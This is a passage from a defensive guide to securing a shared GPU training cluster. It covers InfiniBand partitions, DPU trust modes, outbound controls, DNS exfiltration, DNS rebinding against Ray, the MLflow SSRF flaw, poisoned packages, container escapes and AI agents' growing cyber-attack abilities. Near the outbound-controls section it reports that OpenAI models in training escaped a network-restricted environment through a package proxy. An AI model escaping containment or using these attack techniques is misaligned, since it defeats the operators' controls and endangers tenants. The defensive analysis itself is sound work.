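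Changing the SA_Key would probably not have hidden the list of machines, because `saquery` sends untrusted queries by default, which need no key, according to Debian's manual page. The enhanced trust model would have blocked the query, since a general request for the fabric's machines is not among the few untrusted queries that model allows. Deleting the default partition is not practical because OpenSM always creates it. Making tenants limited members of that partition stops them from reaching each other through it and keeps the subnet manager's connection working.

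The test probably took place in November 2025, judging by the provider's later correspondence with SemiAnalysis. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reports that in August SemiAnalysis had sent the providers it worked with a list of rating criteria that mentioned P_Keys. The provider's marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or rephrase the finding, saying that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025.

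Other operators have made a similar mistake. In *How to configure Partition Key (PKey) to isolate different tenants' traffic*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, an administrator asks why new partitions are not isolating tenants. The port's table in the post still contains 0xffff as well as the new key.

At the second provider, the testers could find 80 machines on the fabric but could not run `ibping`, a basic connection test, between their own four. Nanos and colleagues report that those four machines were full members of both a private partition, 0x7001, and the default partition, 0x7fff. The provider had not set an M_Key, and said it had rushed to hand over the machines before the cluster was ready for production.

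The missing M_Key is a better explanation than the double membership for why the testers could see the 80 machines. They used `ibnetdiscover`, `ibdiagnet` and `ibhosts`, which explore the fabric by sending management packets from switch to switch. InfiniBand does not apply P_Keys to those packets, so the machines would have been visible even with perfect partitions. An M_Key at level 2 would have stopped the tools from reading the machines. The double membership was a separate and more serious fault, because it could have let customers exchange data.

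The failed `ibping` is harder to explain. If the four machines were full members of both partitions, they should have been able to reach each other through either one. But 0x7001 and 0x7fff both have a top bit of 0. If the testers copied these values from a port's table, the machines were limited members of both partitions and could not reach each other through either, which would be enough to explain the failure. Nanos and colleagues may instead have written the partition numbers without the membership bit, in which case the cause remains unclear.

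The `ibping` tool may give a misleading result. In *IB partitioning*, a mailing-list thread from 2012, a developer named Ira suspected that it always used the first key in a port's table. If that is true of current versions, `ibping` could fail on a correctly configured fabric whose first key is the limited default. A short NCCL test is better evidence that training traffic works.

An operator can check for both faults from one of the company's own machines, with the provider's permission:

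- `smpquery PkeyTable -D 0` reads the local port's keys. A tenant's machine should have its own full-member key and 0x7fff, but not 0xffff. If a strict M_Key blocks the command, Linux also lists the keys under `/sys/class/infiniband/`.
- `saquery` asks the directory for machines. It should not list any that belong to other tenants.
- `ibnetdiscover` explores the fabric with management packets. On a shared fabric with the M_Key at level 2, it should fail without the key.

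The operator needs to run all the commands, because the first can pass even when the third reveals every machine. According to *infiniband-diags(8)*, the Linux manual page for the tools, they can work even on a fabric that isn't fully configured, so they are useful before the first job runs.

Partitions also depend on the security of the machines. The second provider used one SSH key that gave root access to every machine, so anyone who stole that key could have logged in to machines on both sides of a partition. Oracle's *InfiniBand Security* warns that a fabric is only as secure as its least secure host.

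### Ethernet, EFA and NVLink

Many GPU clusters run RDMA over Ethernet instead of InfiniBand, using a protocol called RoCE. To separate tenants, the operator usually gives each one a VLAN, a numbered virtual network that the switches keep apart from the others. Ethernet allows 4,094 VLANs. Larger clouds use VXLAN, which wraps each packet inside another and allows about 16 million networks. RoCE's second version puts each message in a UDP packet, which switches can also filter by address. The receiving machine's own firewall still does not see these packets.

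The switch, or a card that the tenant does not control, should assign the VLAN number. If a switch accepts any number the machine sends, a tenant with root access can try to join another tenant's network. On InfiniBand, the subnet manager assigns partitions centrally. NVIDIA, which sells InfiniBand equipment, says this prevents inconsistent rules. Central assignment also means that one wrong default applies to every port, as in the case of the 532 visible endpoints.

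On AWS, the example cluster would use EFA, which has no partition keys for the customer to manage. AWS applies security groups to EFA traffic outside the customer's operating system, so the same group controls both the ordinary network and the fabric. All 16 machines share one security group, so EFA traffic can pass between the two teams despite their NetworkPolicies. The operator has to either give each team its own machines and security group or accept the risk.

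NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, used to stay inside one machine, but in a GB200 NVL72 rack it joins 72 GPUs across 18 machines. A GPU can read or write memory in another machine without using a network card, so P_Keys, VLANs and security groups do not apply to this traffic. NVIDIA's software can divide the rack into NVLink partitions, and its IMEX service controls which processes may share memory between machines. Giving each rack to a single tenant avoids relying on either to separate tenants.

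### Network cards that enforce the rules

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. A provider can enforce the firewall and routing rules for a tenant on the card instead of on the tenant's machine. A tenant with root access to the machine then cannot change the rules, provided that the machine cannot control the card.

The GPU cloud company CoreWeave uses NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs on every machine to handle private networks, encryption and internet connections, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *CoreWeave*. It still uses P_Keys to separate tenants on its InfiniBand fabric. A DPU can filter only the traffic that passes through it, and many clusters use other cards for the GPU fabric. An operator should therefore find out which network a provider means when it says that DPUs isolate its customers.

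BlueField cards use what NVIDIA calls host-trusted mode by default. In this mode, the host machine has a private link to the card's computer through a driver called RShim. NVIDIA documents how an administrator can use the link to restart the card and install a new operating system on it. This is convenient for a company that owns its machines and trusts the people who run them.

Many GPU cloud providers rent out whole machines with root access, so the customer is often the administrator. In the default mode, the customer therefore controls the network card that is supposed to contain them. A malicious customer could replace the card's software and remove its rules. Reinstalling the machine's operating system does not alter the card, so the next customer could receive a machine whose network card is still compromised.

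Zero-trust mode closes this path. It disables RShim, restricts the machine's ability to install firmware and prevents it from taking control of the card's ports. A customer can check for the link by looking for the device `/dev/rshim0` or the network interface `tmfifo_net0`. Neither should exist on a machine that a provider rents to different customers. The provider should also reinstall the card's software and firmware between customers, in case someone used the link before the provider closed it.

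Nanos and colleagues found the link on at least one machine, but they checked only a handful of providers, too few to show how common the fault is. They do not report using the link to change the card's rules. Cards in zero-trust mode still need updates. CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in a management interface on BlueField and other NVIDIA cards, may let a highly privileged user run code there. NVIDIA's advisory does not specify whether the flaw involves RShim.

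### Choosing how to divide the fabric

The operator can give each tenant a separate fabric, divide a shared one into partitions, or enforce the rules on DPUs. The choice depends on how much the tenants trust each other and how much one wrong setting could expose.

| Method | Extra cost | What one mistake can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated fabric | Separate switches and cables; idle GPUs that other tenants cannot use | Both fabrics, if someone connects them |
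| Partitions | No extra hardware, but careful management of the keys | Every machine on the fabric, if the default partition has full members |
| DPU rules | A DPU in every machine; new software and firmware between tenants | Networks that the card can reach, if a tenant controls it |

A dedicated fabric is the easiest to check, because its isolation does not depend on a key to keep other tenants out. It also lets a tenant use SHARP, a feature of InfiniBand switches that adds up gradients inside the network and can speed up training. CoreWeave does not allow SHARP on shared fabrics for its customers with the highest security requirements.

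Prices for isolation alone are hard to find. CoreWeave charges about 10–15% more per GPU-hour than direct competitors, but that premium also covers support and reliability. For 128 GPUs at $3 an hour, it would come to about $336,000–$505,000 a year.

For two teams at one company, partitions are usually sensible. Neither team is likely to attack the other deliberately, and giving each a dedicated fabric would prevent either from using all 128 GPUs. The operator should make the machines limited members of the default partition, set the M_Key to level 2 and repeat the three checks after every change to the fabric. A provider whose customers do not know each other should add zero-trust DPUs on the networks those DPUs serve, and offer a dedicated fabric to customers who could not accept being exposed by one wrong partition key.

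## Restricting what the cluster can contact

The rules so far limit who can send work to the example cluster and which of its machines can exchange data. Hostile code can still arrive by a permitted route, such as an engineer's stolen SSH key or a malicious package that a job installs. That code usually needs outgoing connections to download more tools, send data out or receive instructions. Outbound controls can block those connections by limiting the destinations the cluster may contact.

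Many companies leave outgoing traffic open. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* explains that teams worry about breaking applications and see the risk as less immediate than an attack from outside.

Even strict outbound rules cannot make up for missing inbound ones, because the firewall automatically allows replies to inbound connections, and those replies can contain data. Anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard can read job output this way, as the second ShadowRay group did.

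### What a training job needs from outside

A training job needs only a few outside services, and a cluster on AWS can reach most of them privately, usually through a VPC endpoint, which connects the company's VPC to one cloud service. According to AWS, machines with an endpoint for S3, its object storage service, can reach their data without an internet gateway or NAT device.

| Need | Private route | Outbound rule for the cluster's security group |
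|---|---|---|
| Datasets | S3 endpoint, read-only | TCP 443 to S3's address list |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the model) | S3 endpoint, with write access to one bucket | TCP 443 to S3's address list |
| Container images | Endpoints for Amazon's image registry | TCP 443 to the endpoints' group |
| Python packages | The company's package mirror | TCP 443 to the mirror's group |
| Metrics and logs | Endpoint for Amazon CloudWatch | TCP 443 to the endpoints' group |
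| Time | Amazon's time service, at a local address | None |
| Name lookup | The VPC's built-in resolver | None |
| Anything else | Filtering proxy | The proxy's port |

The group also keeps its rule allowing all traffic between members. The built-in time and name lookup services need no rule because security groups do not filter traffic to them.

Many teams send their metrics to an experiment tracker on the internet. If anyone can open an account there, an intruder can open one and upload data from the cluster to it, so a tracker that the company runs itself is safer.

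The training code itself can run with even less network access, as in AWS SageMaker's network isolation mode, where separate processes on each machine handle data transfers and logs. An operator can partly copy this design by loading the dataset onto the machines before the job starts.

### Denying everything else

AWS gives every new security group an outbound rule that allows all traffic. The operator replaces that rule with the ones in the table. The operator also removes any route to a NAT gateway from the cluster's subnets and puts the proxy in a separate subnet that has such a route. The 16 machines then have no direct route to the internet, even if someone later adds an outbound rule that is too broad.

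The S3 endpoint needs its own policy. If the operator does not write one, AWS attaches a default that allows full access to the service, including for users from other AWS accounts, as the IT services company Claranet (2025) points out. The example company replaces it with this one:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadDatasets",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": "*",
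      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-datasets",
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-datasets/*"
      ],
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceAccount": "111122223333"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ReadAndWriteCheckpoints",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
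      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-checkpoints",
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-checkpoints/*"
      ],
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceAccount": "111122223333"}
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy names both the buckets and the account that owns them. AWS recommends naming the account when a bucket belongs to a partner, because the partner might delete the bucket and a stranger could then create one with the same name. The policy grants no permissions by itself, so each job still needs credentials that allow it to use the buckets.

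Some buckets the cluster needs belong to AWS rather than the company. Amazon's image registry stores the contents of container images in one of them, so the machines cannot download images with only the two statements above. The operator has to add a read-only exception for that bucket.

A package mirror is an internal server with copies of the packages that jobs install. The company chooses which packages and versions to import, so a newly published version cannot reach the cluster until the company imports it. The mirror does not detect malicious packages.

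The remaining traffic goes through the proxy, which allows connections only to listed websites. AWS Network Firewall can do similar filtering without any change to the training software, but its domain lists have three limitations, which AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* explains:

- The firewall reads the site's name from the client's own request. A hostile program can state an approved name while connecting to a different address. A newer option also checks that the address belongs to the approved name.
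- An allow-list covers only web traffic. A plain command-line connection on port 443 is not web traffic, so it passes unless the firewall's default is to drop whatever no rule allows.
- By default, the lists apply only to traffic from the firewall's own VPC. If the company runs one central firewall for several VPCs, the operator has to add the cluster's address range to the `HOME_NET` setting.

AWS says that since February 2025 the firewall can also build a domain list from the traffic it observes. This saves work, but someone has to review the list before using it, because if an intruder is already in the cluster, the list will include the intruder's servers.

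### The service that hands out credentials

Every AWS machine can query a metadata service at the address 169.254.169.254. The service describes the machine and gives out temporary credentials for the machine's cloud role, the set of permissions AWS grants it. Azure and Google Cloud have similar services. According to *Kubernetes Security Best Practices*, from the Linux company SUSE, pods can also reach these services by default and may find the credentials that the machine uses to join Kubernetes. A security group cannot block access to the metadata service.

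The operator can limit access by requiring IMDSv2, the service's second version, and setting its hop limit to 1. In IMDSv2, a program must first obtain a token, and the hop limit sets how many network steps the reply with the token may take. A pod with its own network address is usually one step further away than the machine, so the reply never reaches it. The monitoring company Datadog warns in *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* that requiring IMDSv2 is not enough without the hop limit.

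The hop limit does not stop every container from reaching the metadata service. The security company Latacora tested it on Amazon's container service, ECS, and reported in *ECS on EC2* (2025) that a limit of 1 blocked containers in bridge mode, which puts them behind a virtual network on the machine. Containers that used the machine's own network could still reach the metadata service, as could those in `awsvpc` mode, which gives each task its own network interface.

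On Kubernetes, a NetworkPolicy can add a second barrier. Policies can only allow traffic, so the operator writes an egress rule that permits a range of addresses `except` 169.254.169.254 and checks that no other policy permits that address.

Neither barrier is reliable for pods on the host's network, which GPU training often uses. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* recommends forbidding host networking for untrusted pods. If a job needs host networking, the operator should assume the job can obtain the machine's credentials and give the machine's role as few permissions as possible. A bucket policy can also require requests to arrive through the company's endpoint, so that stolen credentials do not work on that bucket from elsewhere.

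Blocking the service may break jobs that use the machine's credentials to read data. Those jobs need their own credentials, limited to their team's buckets. Datadog recommends the Managed Kubernetes Auditing Toolkit for checking that pods cannot reach the service.

### Leaks through DNS and allowed services

A machine without an internet route can still send data out through DNS. It sends the VPC's resolver a query for a name, and the resolver forwards the query to the name server responsible for that domain. An attacker who runs that server receives whatever text the machine put in the name. According to AWS, security groups, network access lists and Network Firewall do not filter queries to the built-in resolver.

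DNS queries can carry data out of the cluster slowly, but fast enough to steal passwords. If each query carried 150 bytes, most access keys would fit in one query. The weights of a one-billion-parameter model, at 4 GB, would need about 27 million queries. AWS limits each network interface to 1,024 packets per second to the resolver, so sending the weights from one machine would take about seven hours.

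AWS's DNS Firewall can restrict lookups to a list of approved names. The firewall answers normally when a query matches no rule, according to AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works*, so the list needs a final rule that blocks all other names. It can also look for queries that seem to carry hidden data, at one of three confidence levels. The low level catches the most but raises more false alarms. On Kubernetes, pods usually send their queries through a shared DNS service, so the firewall's log may show that service's address instead of the job's. The operator then needs the Kubernetes DNS log to find the job.

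DNS Firewall does not block connections to an IP address, because those need no lookup. It also does not inspect queries that a program sends directly to an outside resolver. The deny-by-default rules have to block both.

An intruder can also copy data out through an allowed storage service by using their own account. The endpoint policy above prevents this for S3, but only for traffic that passes through the endpoint. If the proxy allows every name ending in `.amazonaws.com`, an intruder can reach their own bucket through the proxy instead.

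Azure's training machines need access to Azure Storage, but general access could let a malicious insider write data to any storage account. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning data exfiltration prevention* therefore recommends a service endpoint policy that names the permitted accounts. It considers Azure's login and management services low-risk because an insider could not write data to them.

Microsoft's test works for other sites too, but the operator should also ask whether a stranger can publish files there. GitHub, Docker Hub and Hugging Face fail both tests because anyone can open an account to upload and share files. A filter that checks only the site's name cannot distinguish the company's GitHub repository from an attacker's. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check the full web address, but it also has access to every password and token that passes through it. The operator can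 avoid both problems by copying the necessary repositories to an internal server.

### Testing the rules against ShadowRay 2.0

The second ShadowRay campaign is a useful test of outbound rules because it used several different routes. The table compares three sets of outbound rules for a cluster whose dashboard the attackers can already reach. The two sets with named sites also restrict DNS to approved names and drop all other outgoing traffic. The ports and addresses come from the indicators that Lumelsky and Elbaz published.

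| Stage | Any destination on port 443 | Named sites, including GitHub | Named sites, no public code hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback that identifies victims | Web request on port 80 fails; DNS lookup succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Scripts from GitLab | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Scripts and miners from GitHub | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Downloads from numeric addresses on ports 80, 666 and 8000 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
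| Reverse shells | Succeeds on 443; fails on seven other ports | Fails | Fails |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Main pool succeeds on 443; two others fail | Fails | Fails |
| Attacks on other Ray clusters at port 8265 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Spread to the cluster's other machines | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A rule allowing outbound traffic to any destination on port 443 would have stopped very little. The attackers could still have downloaded their tools, opened a reverse shell and mined cryptocurrency. The rule would have blocked seven of the eight ports used for reverse shells, but the attackers needed only one. Microsoft's *Configure inbound and outbound network traffic* shows that nearly every service Azure's training machines need also uses port 443, so operators have an understandable reason to write such a rule. Because legitimate and hostile traffic both use that port, the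 rule has to specify the destination as well.

Allowing GitHub would have let the attackers install the miner but not connect it to a pool. They might have found another way to reach one, since they had adapted quickly to failed jobs and to losing their GitLab account. The results therefore apply only to the campaign as it ran.

The operator should also send alerts for suspicious blocked connections rather than only record them. Training jobs have no ordinary reason to look up a mining pool or connect to port 48331 on an unfamiliar address.

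None of the outbound rules would have stopped the attackers from running code on all 16 machines, or from deleting the checkpoints if the job's credentials allowed it. The attackers could also still have searched a job's settings for credentials, because that requires no outbound connection.

### Treating the mirror and the proxy as part of the boundary

The cluster's machines can contact the mirror and the proxy, and both may have internet access. An intruder who takes over either one can bypass the cluster's own network rules. In 2026, models that OpenAI was training got out of a network-restricted environment through a shared package proxy, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

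OpenAI has since built controls meant to keep an intruder who compromises a single workload or supporting service from reaching the internet or other internal networks. The example company can apply the same principle by dividing the mirror's work between two machines. An importer outside the cluster's network downloads approved packages and puts them in a storage bucket. The mirror reads from that bucket and has no internet route, so an intruder who took it over would still be confined within the boundary.

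The proxy needs an internet connection to work, so its traffic needs a second limit that the proxy does not control. A separate network firewall can provide this by applying the same list of approved sites to that traffic. The firewall and the proxy should have different administrator credentials, or one stolen password could compromise both.

The operator should install security updates on these servers as quickly as on a VPN gateway. Jobs should be able to read packages but not upload or change them, because otherwise one team's job could plant code in a package that the other team installs. Each job should log in with its own credentials, so that the logs identify the job as well as the machine. The company keeps those logs in the management zone, where an intruder on the mirror cannot erase them.

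Attackers already target similar services. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems, including some that exploited LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models. The attackers collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Gateways are attractive targets partly because they often store keys for many other services.

### What blocked downloads cost researchers

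Strict outbound rules can interrupt work. A training script may download a small file, such as the vocabulary for a language model, only after all the machines have started. If the proxy blocks the file, the whole job waits or fails. At $3 per GPU-hour, leaving 128 GPUs idle for two hours until someone approves the download costs $768, plus the researcher's time. Running the script first on one small machine with the same outbound rules would find most of these failures cheaply.

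The controls also take work to run. *Challenges implementing egress controls in a large AWS environment* (2025) describes the difficulties an engineer at the payments company Block had in applying AWS's outbound controls to many terabytes of traffic a day, including limits in the services, ways around the controls and unexpected behavior. The controls should be easier to run on the example cluster because its largest transfers, datasets and checkpoints, go through the S3 endpoint instead of the proxy.

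OpenAI says strengthening its research environments took substantial engineering effort and delayed its most advanced research. That work also included new monitoring and a pause in training, so it does not show how much effort or delay outbound rules alone would involve.

Exceptions may weaken the rules more than any single mistake in the original design. Microsoft lists the sites that an Azure workspace may need for common Python packages, the Visual Studio Code editor and Hugging Face models. The three lists contain 26 entries, 12 of which are wildcards that admit every name under a domain, and Microsoft notes that the package list is incomplete. The editor's list includes `raw.githubusercontent.com`, which serves files from any public GitHub repository, so a company that allows it for researchers' editors also lets an intruder download scripts from GitHub.

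The example company can avoid many exceptions by importing the requested file instead of allowing the cluster to contact the site that hosts it. It can also give researchers a separate machine with internet access and no confidential data, where they can try new packages before requesting them on the cluster. If a site needs an exception, the operator records who asked for it and sets an end date. The operator can then use the proxy's log to find unused exceptions and remove them before they expire.

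## Attacks that come through a correctly drawn boundary

The example cluster's firewall rules identify senders by where their traffic comes from. They let 17 machines submit work, and any program on those machines can do so, regardless of who wrote or started it. An attacker who controls one of those programs can therefore submit work without finding a mistake in the rules.

Suppose each admitted machine has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. With the original 2,016 machines, at least one compromise was practically certain, while with 17 the chance is about 16%. Narrowing the boundary helps a great deal, but no firewall rule removes the remaining risk. In practice, the machines are not independent, because all 16 cluster machines install the same packages and one bad release can reach them together.

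### How a web page could send commands to Ray

A developer's browser can connect to any service on the same laptop, including one that listens only on loopback. Ray's developers knew that a hostile web page might use this to submit jobs, so they tried to block requests from browsers. Ray rejected any request whose User-Agent header, which identifies the sending program, began with "Mozilla," as it does in all common browsers. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) reproduces the code, including a comment that describes the check as "very weak, but hard for a browser to bypass."

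The header check was easy to bypass in Firefox and Safari. Both follow the Fetch specification, which defines how scripts on a web page make requests and lets them change the header. The attack did not work in Chrome, where a bug prevents the change.

A hostile page also had to get around the same-origin policy, the browser rule that restricts what a page from one site can do with another. The policy compares the protocol, host name and port, but not the network address behind the name. A technique called DNS rebinding takes advantage of this:

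1. The developer opens a page on the attacker's domain, perhaps through a link or an advertisement. The attacker's server delivers it on port 8265, the port that Ray uses.
2. The attacker changes the domain's DNS record so that the name now leads to 127.0.0.1, the laptop itself.
3. A script on the page sends another request to the same name and port. The browser looks up the name again and connects to Ray.
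4. The browser still treats the destination as the attacker's site, so it lets the script send a job with an altered User-Agent header. Ray runs the job.

The changed DNS record can also point to a private address on the company network. The browser then carries the attacker's commands to a Ray cluster that the attacker could not reach directly. The firewall allows the connection because it comes from a permitted laptop.

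The table shows how this flaw, CVE-2025-62593, would affect the example company if an engineer used Firefox or Safari, Ray was older than version 2.52.0, and nothing else on the network blocked DNS rebinding.

| Where Ray runs | How the engineer reaches it | Can the page submit a job? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's laptop | Loopback | Yes, on the laptop |
| Cluster | Directly from the office network | Yes, at the head node's private address |
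| Cluster | Open SSH tunnel | Yes, through port 8265 on the laptop |
| Cluster | SSH tunnel, currently closed | No |
| Cluster | Identity-checking proxy | No, because the browser does not send the proxy's login to the attacker's domain |

The company's security groups removed the direct route from the office, so a web page can attack the cluster only while an engineer has a tunnel open. The logs of such an attack are misleading because the gateway records an ordinary session by that engineer, and the hostile job reaches the head node from its loopback address.

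A company can block DNS rebinding by configuring its DNS resolver to reject public names that resolve to private addresses. According to OSV's advisory, few corporate networks are likely to do this. Browser makers have known about the attack for 19 years but have only recently begun to restrict it, for example through Chrome's Local Network Access. They withdrew an earlier attempt, so an operator should not rely on the browser alone.

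### The fix and Anyscale's response

Ray 2.52.0, released on November 26, 2025, replaced the header check with stronger controls on requests from web pages. On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal civilian agencies until August 20 to deal with it. CISA does not publish details of such attacks, and The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that the agency lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "unknown." The listing therefore confirms that attacks happened, but not how many or whether any reached a training cluster.

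Anyscale accepted the listing. Saglam called it accurate and said that every release since November 2025 had included the fix. He described upgrading as the whole remedy. That is correct for this flaw, but an upgraded Ray still trusts other programs inside the boundary. OSV's advisory is more critical and blames the long-standing decision to leave authentication out of Ray's job endpoints.

Saglam's advice partly supports that criticism. He recommends turning on Ray's token because a hostile web page cannot read or guess it, so the token would stop the attack even if the browser's protections failed. He also calls isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other." In 2023, Anyscale defended the lack of authentication on the grounds that the security boundary lay outside the cluster. Its newer position gives operators a good reason not to treat a firewall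 as a complete substitute for authentication.

### Internal services that make requests for an attacker

An attacker can also relay requests through a server inside the boundary. The example company may run its own experiment tracker to keep its metrics off the internet, and MLflow is a popular open-source program for this. MLflow can send webhooks, which are short web requests that notify another program of a change, and it has a function for testing them.

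Before version 3.15.0, anyone who could reach an MLflow server could use its test function without logging in and make the server send requests to internal addresses, an attack called server-side request forgery. The server checked the destination to block such requests, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), it checked only the original web address and followed redirects without checking them. It also looked up the host name again before connecting, which made DNS rebinding possible here too. Because the server returned the response to the caller, an attacker could read internal pages through it.

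The security company WatchTowr reported that attackers began exploiting the MLflow flaw within hours after it received a CVE number in August 2026 (SecurityWeek, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*). The attackers made cloud-hosted servers request credentials from their metadata services, then collected them from the responses. CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to install the fix.

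Those attackers probably reached the servers from the internet, which the example company's boundary would prevent. But every training job has to reach the tracker to record its results. A hostile job could use the flaw to obtain the tracker's cloud credentials, which may give it access to storage that its own credentials don't cover. If the tracker were also in the cluster's security group, the job could probably use it to read pages from the other team's Ray dashboard, unless that dashboard listened only on loopback.

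The operator should limit the damage by giving the tracker its own security group, so that the cluster can connect to the tracker on one port but the tracker cannot open connections to the cluster. The tracker's logs may also show test requests that nobody on the team made. Upgrading to MLflow 3.15.0 removes the flaw. Requiring IMDSv2 would probably also have protected the credentials, because an attacker who controls only the destination of a request usually cannot obtain the token needed to read them.

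### Malicious packages

A malicious package enters the cluster as part of an ordinary job and runs with that job's permissions. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. In 1.82.7, Datadog Security Labs found the malicious code in the package's normal program files, so checking only the installation scripts would have missed it.

According to the AI company FutureSearch, the malware collected credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It then looked for a Kubernetes service-account token, which lets a pod send commands to the system that manages the cluster. If it found one, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and start a privileged pod on each machine to install a back door on the machine itself. If the token had enough permissions, one infected package could therefore take over the whole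 cluster without exploiting any flaw in Kubernetes.

Strict outbound rules would have stopped the malware from sending the credentials to that address. NetworkPolicies would have done little against the privileged pods, because Kubernetes starts them. The operator can prevent the malware from creating those pods by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` for pods that do not need to manage the cluster, which includes most training workers. A Ray head node that adjusts the number of workers needs a token, so the operator should limit that token's permissions to the head node's namespace. If the operator has turned on Kubernetes' audit log, it records attempts to create the privileged pods, whose names begin with `node-setup-`, according to Datadog Security Labs.

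A month later, on April 30, 2026, attackers did the same thing to PyTorch Lightning, a package that many teams use to organize training code, publishing infected versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* describes malware that stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other projects. Such malware can get around a network boundary. If a researcher installs the package on a laptop that can reach the company's code repository, the malware may infect a project there, and the next training job then brings the malware into the cluster.

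A package mirror can prevent this if the company waits, for example a week, before importing new releases, so that other users have time to discover a problem. Urgent security fixes need an exception. Removing an infected version is not enough once it has run. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508*, the Lightning maintainers advise users to assume that the system may be compromised, replace every exposed credential and rebuild from a clean copy. On the example cluster, the exposed credentials would include the storage credentials of every job that installed the package.

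### Stolen notebook and build-server accounts

Researchers often explore data in notebooks. A notebook server must hold or obtain credentials for the data it opens, and some of those credentials may also give access to systems deeper in the network.

An attack on Marimo, an open-source notebook program, followed such a path. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) reports findings by the cloud security company Sysdig. The attacker used a flaw that let anyone run code without logging in to take an AWS credential from the server. With that credential, the attacker retrieved a private SSH key from AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and keys, and used it to log in to a bastion host.

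The eight seconds in the headline began when the attacker opened a new connection to the notebook and ended with the login at the bastion, so they exclude preparation time. If the published times share a time zone, the attacker had first connected about six hours earlier, and the whole session lasted nine hours and involved more than 850 commands. Even so, once the attacker had written the script, nobody could have read an alert and responded before it finished.

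The example company's gateway is also a bastion host, so a similar theft would let an intruder through the boundary with a valid key. The intruder would still have to use the gateway, whose log records the key and the source address. Multi-factor authentication at the gateway would probably have stopped a script that had only the key. The operator should also keep SSH keys out of any store that a notebook's cloud role can read.

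Build servers, which test and package software automatically, create a similar risk. The LiteLLM attack began on one when the LiteLLM maker's build process used a poisoned version of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, according to the security site BeyondMachines. A build server can often publish packages or start jobs without human approval. If the example company's build server starts a training run every night, whoever controls the server can run code on the cluster. Multi-factor authentication is hard to apply because no one is present to approve the login. The company can limit the damage by giving the server a short-lived credential that can start only one approved job.

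An attacker may not need to steal an account. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used AI models to look for mistakes in a staging copy of its research platform. In two weeks, it found a previously unknown cloud misconfiguration that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

### Container escapes

Containers are supposed to isolate a job's code from the host machine. CVE-2025-23266 broke that isolation in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host shortly before a container starts. In vulnerable versions, the helper accepted settings from the container image, so a crafted image could make it load an attacker's code. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.17.8.

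The flaw still worked in 2026. Nanos and colleagues used it to escape from containers at several GPU cloud providers and gain root on the underlying virtual machines. A virtual machine has its own operating system, separate from the physical server's, so the testers still faced another barrier before the hardware, which they did not try to break through. Their results show the value of a second layer of isolation, but not how well it would have resisted an attack.

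In the example, each training pod occupies a whole machine, so an intruder who escapes a pod does not directly reach the other team's jobs. But an intruder with root on the machine can turn off its NetworkPolicies, use its cloud credentials and send traffic over the GPU fabric. Rules enforced outside the machine, such as AWS security groups and partition-key checks at InfiniBand switches, still apply. The other team's machines should also keep refusing connections from the compromised machine, because they enforce their own incoming rules.

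The operator can run `nvidia-ctk --version` on each machine to check whether the toolkit needs an update. Accepting container images only from the company's own registry makes it harder for an outsider to introduce a malicious one, but it offers less protection against an attacker who has stolen an engineer's account with permission to upload images.

### How far AI systems get from one foothold

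An attacker who has taken over one machine usually has to search for others, collect credentials and work out which ones give access to the next machine. This used to take hours of skilled work, but AI systems can now do much of it.

AISI measures this on a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four subnets, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with 10 million tokens each, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Letting models process 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the best single run reached step 22. According to The Decoder, a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks.

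Such attempts are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. For $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus 4.6 or 21 with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 got as far as a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier. Attackers can also run it on their own hardware, where no AI company can monitor or block it.

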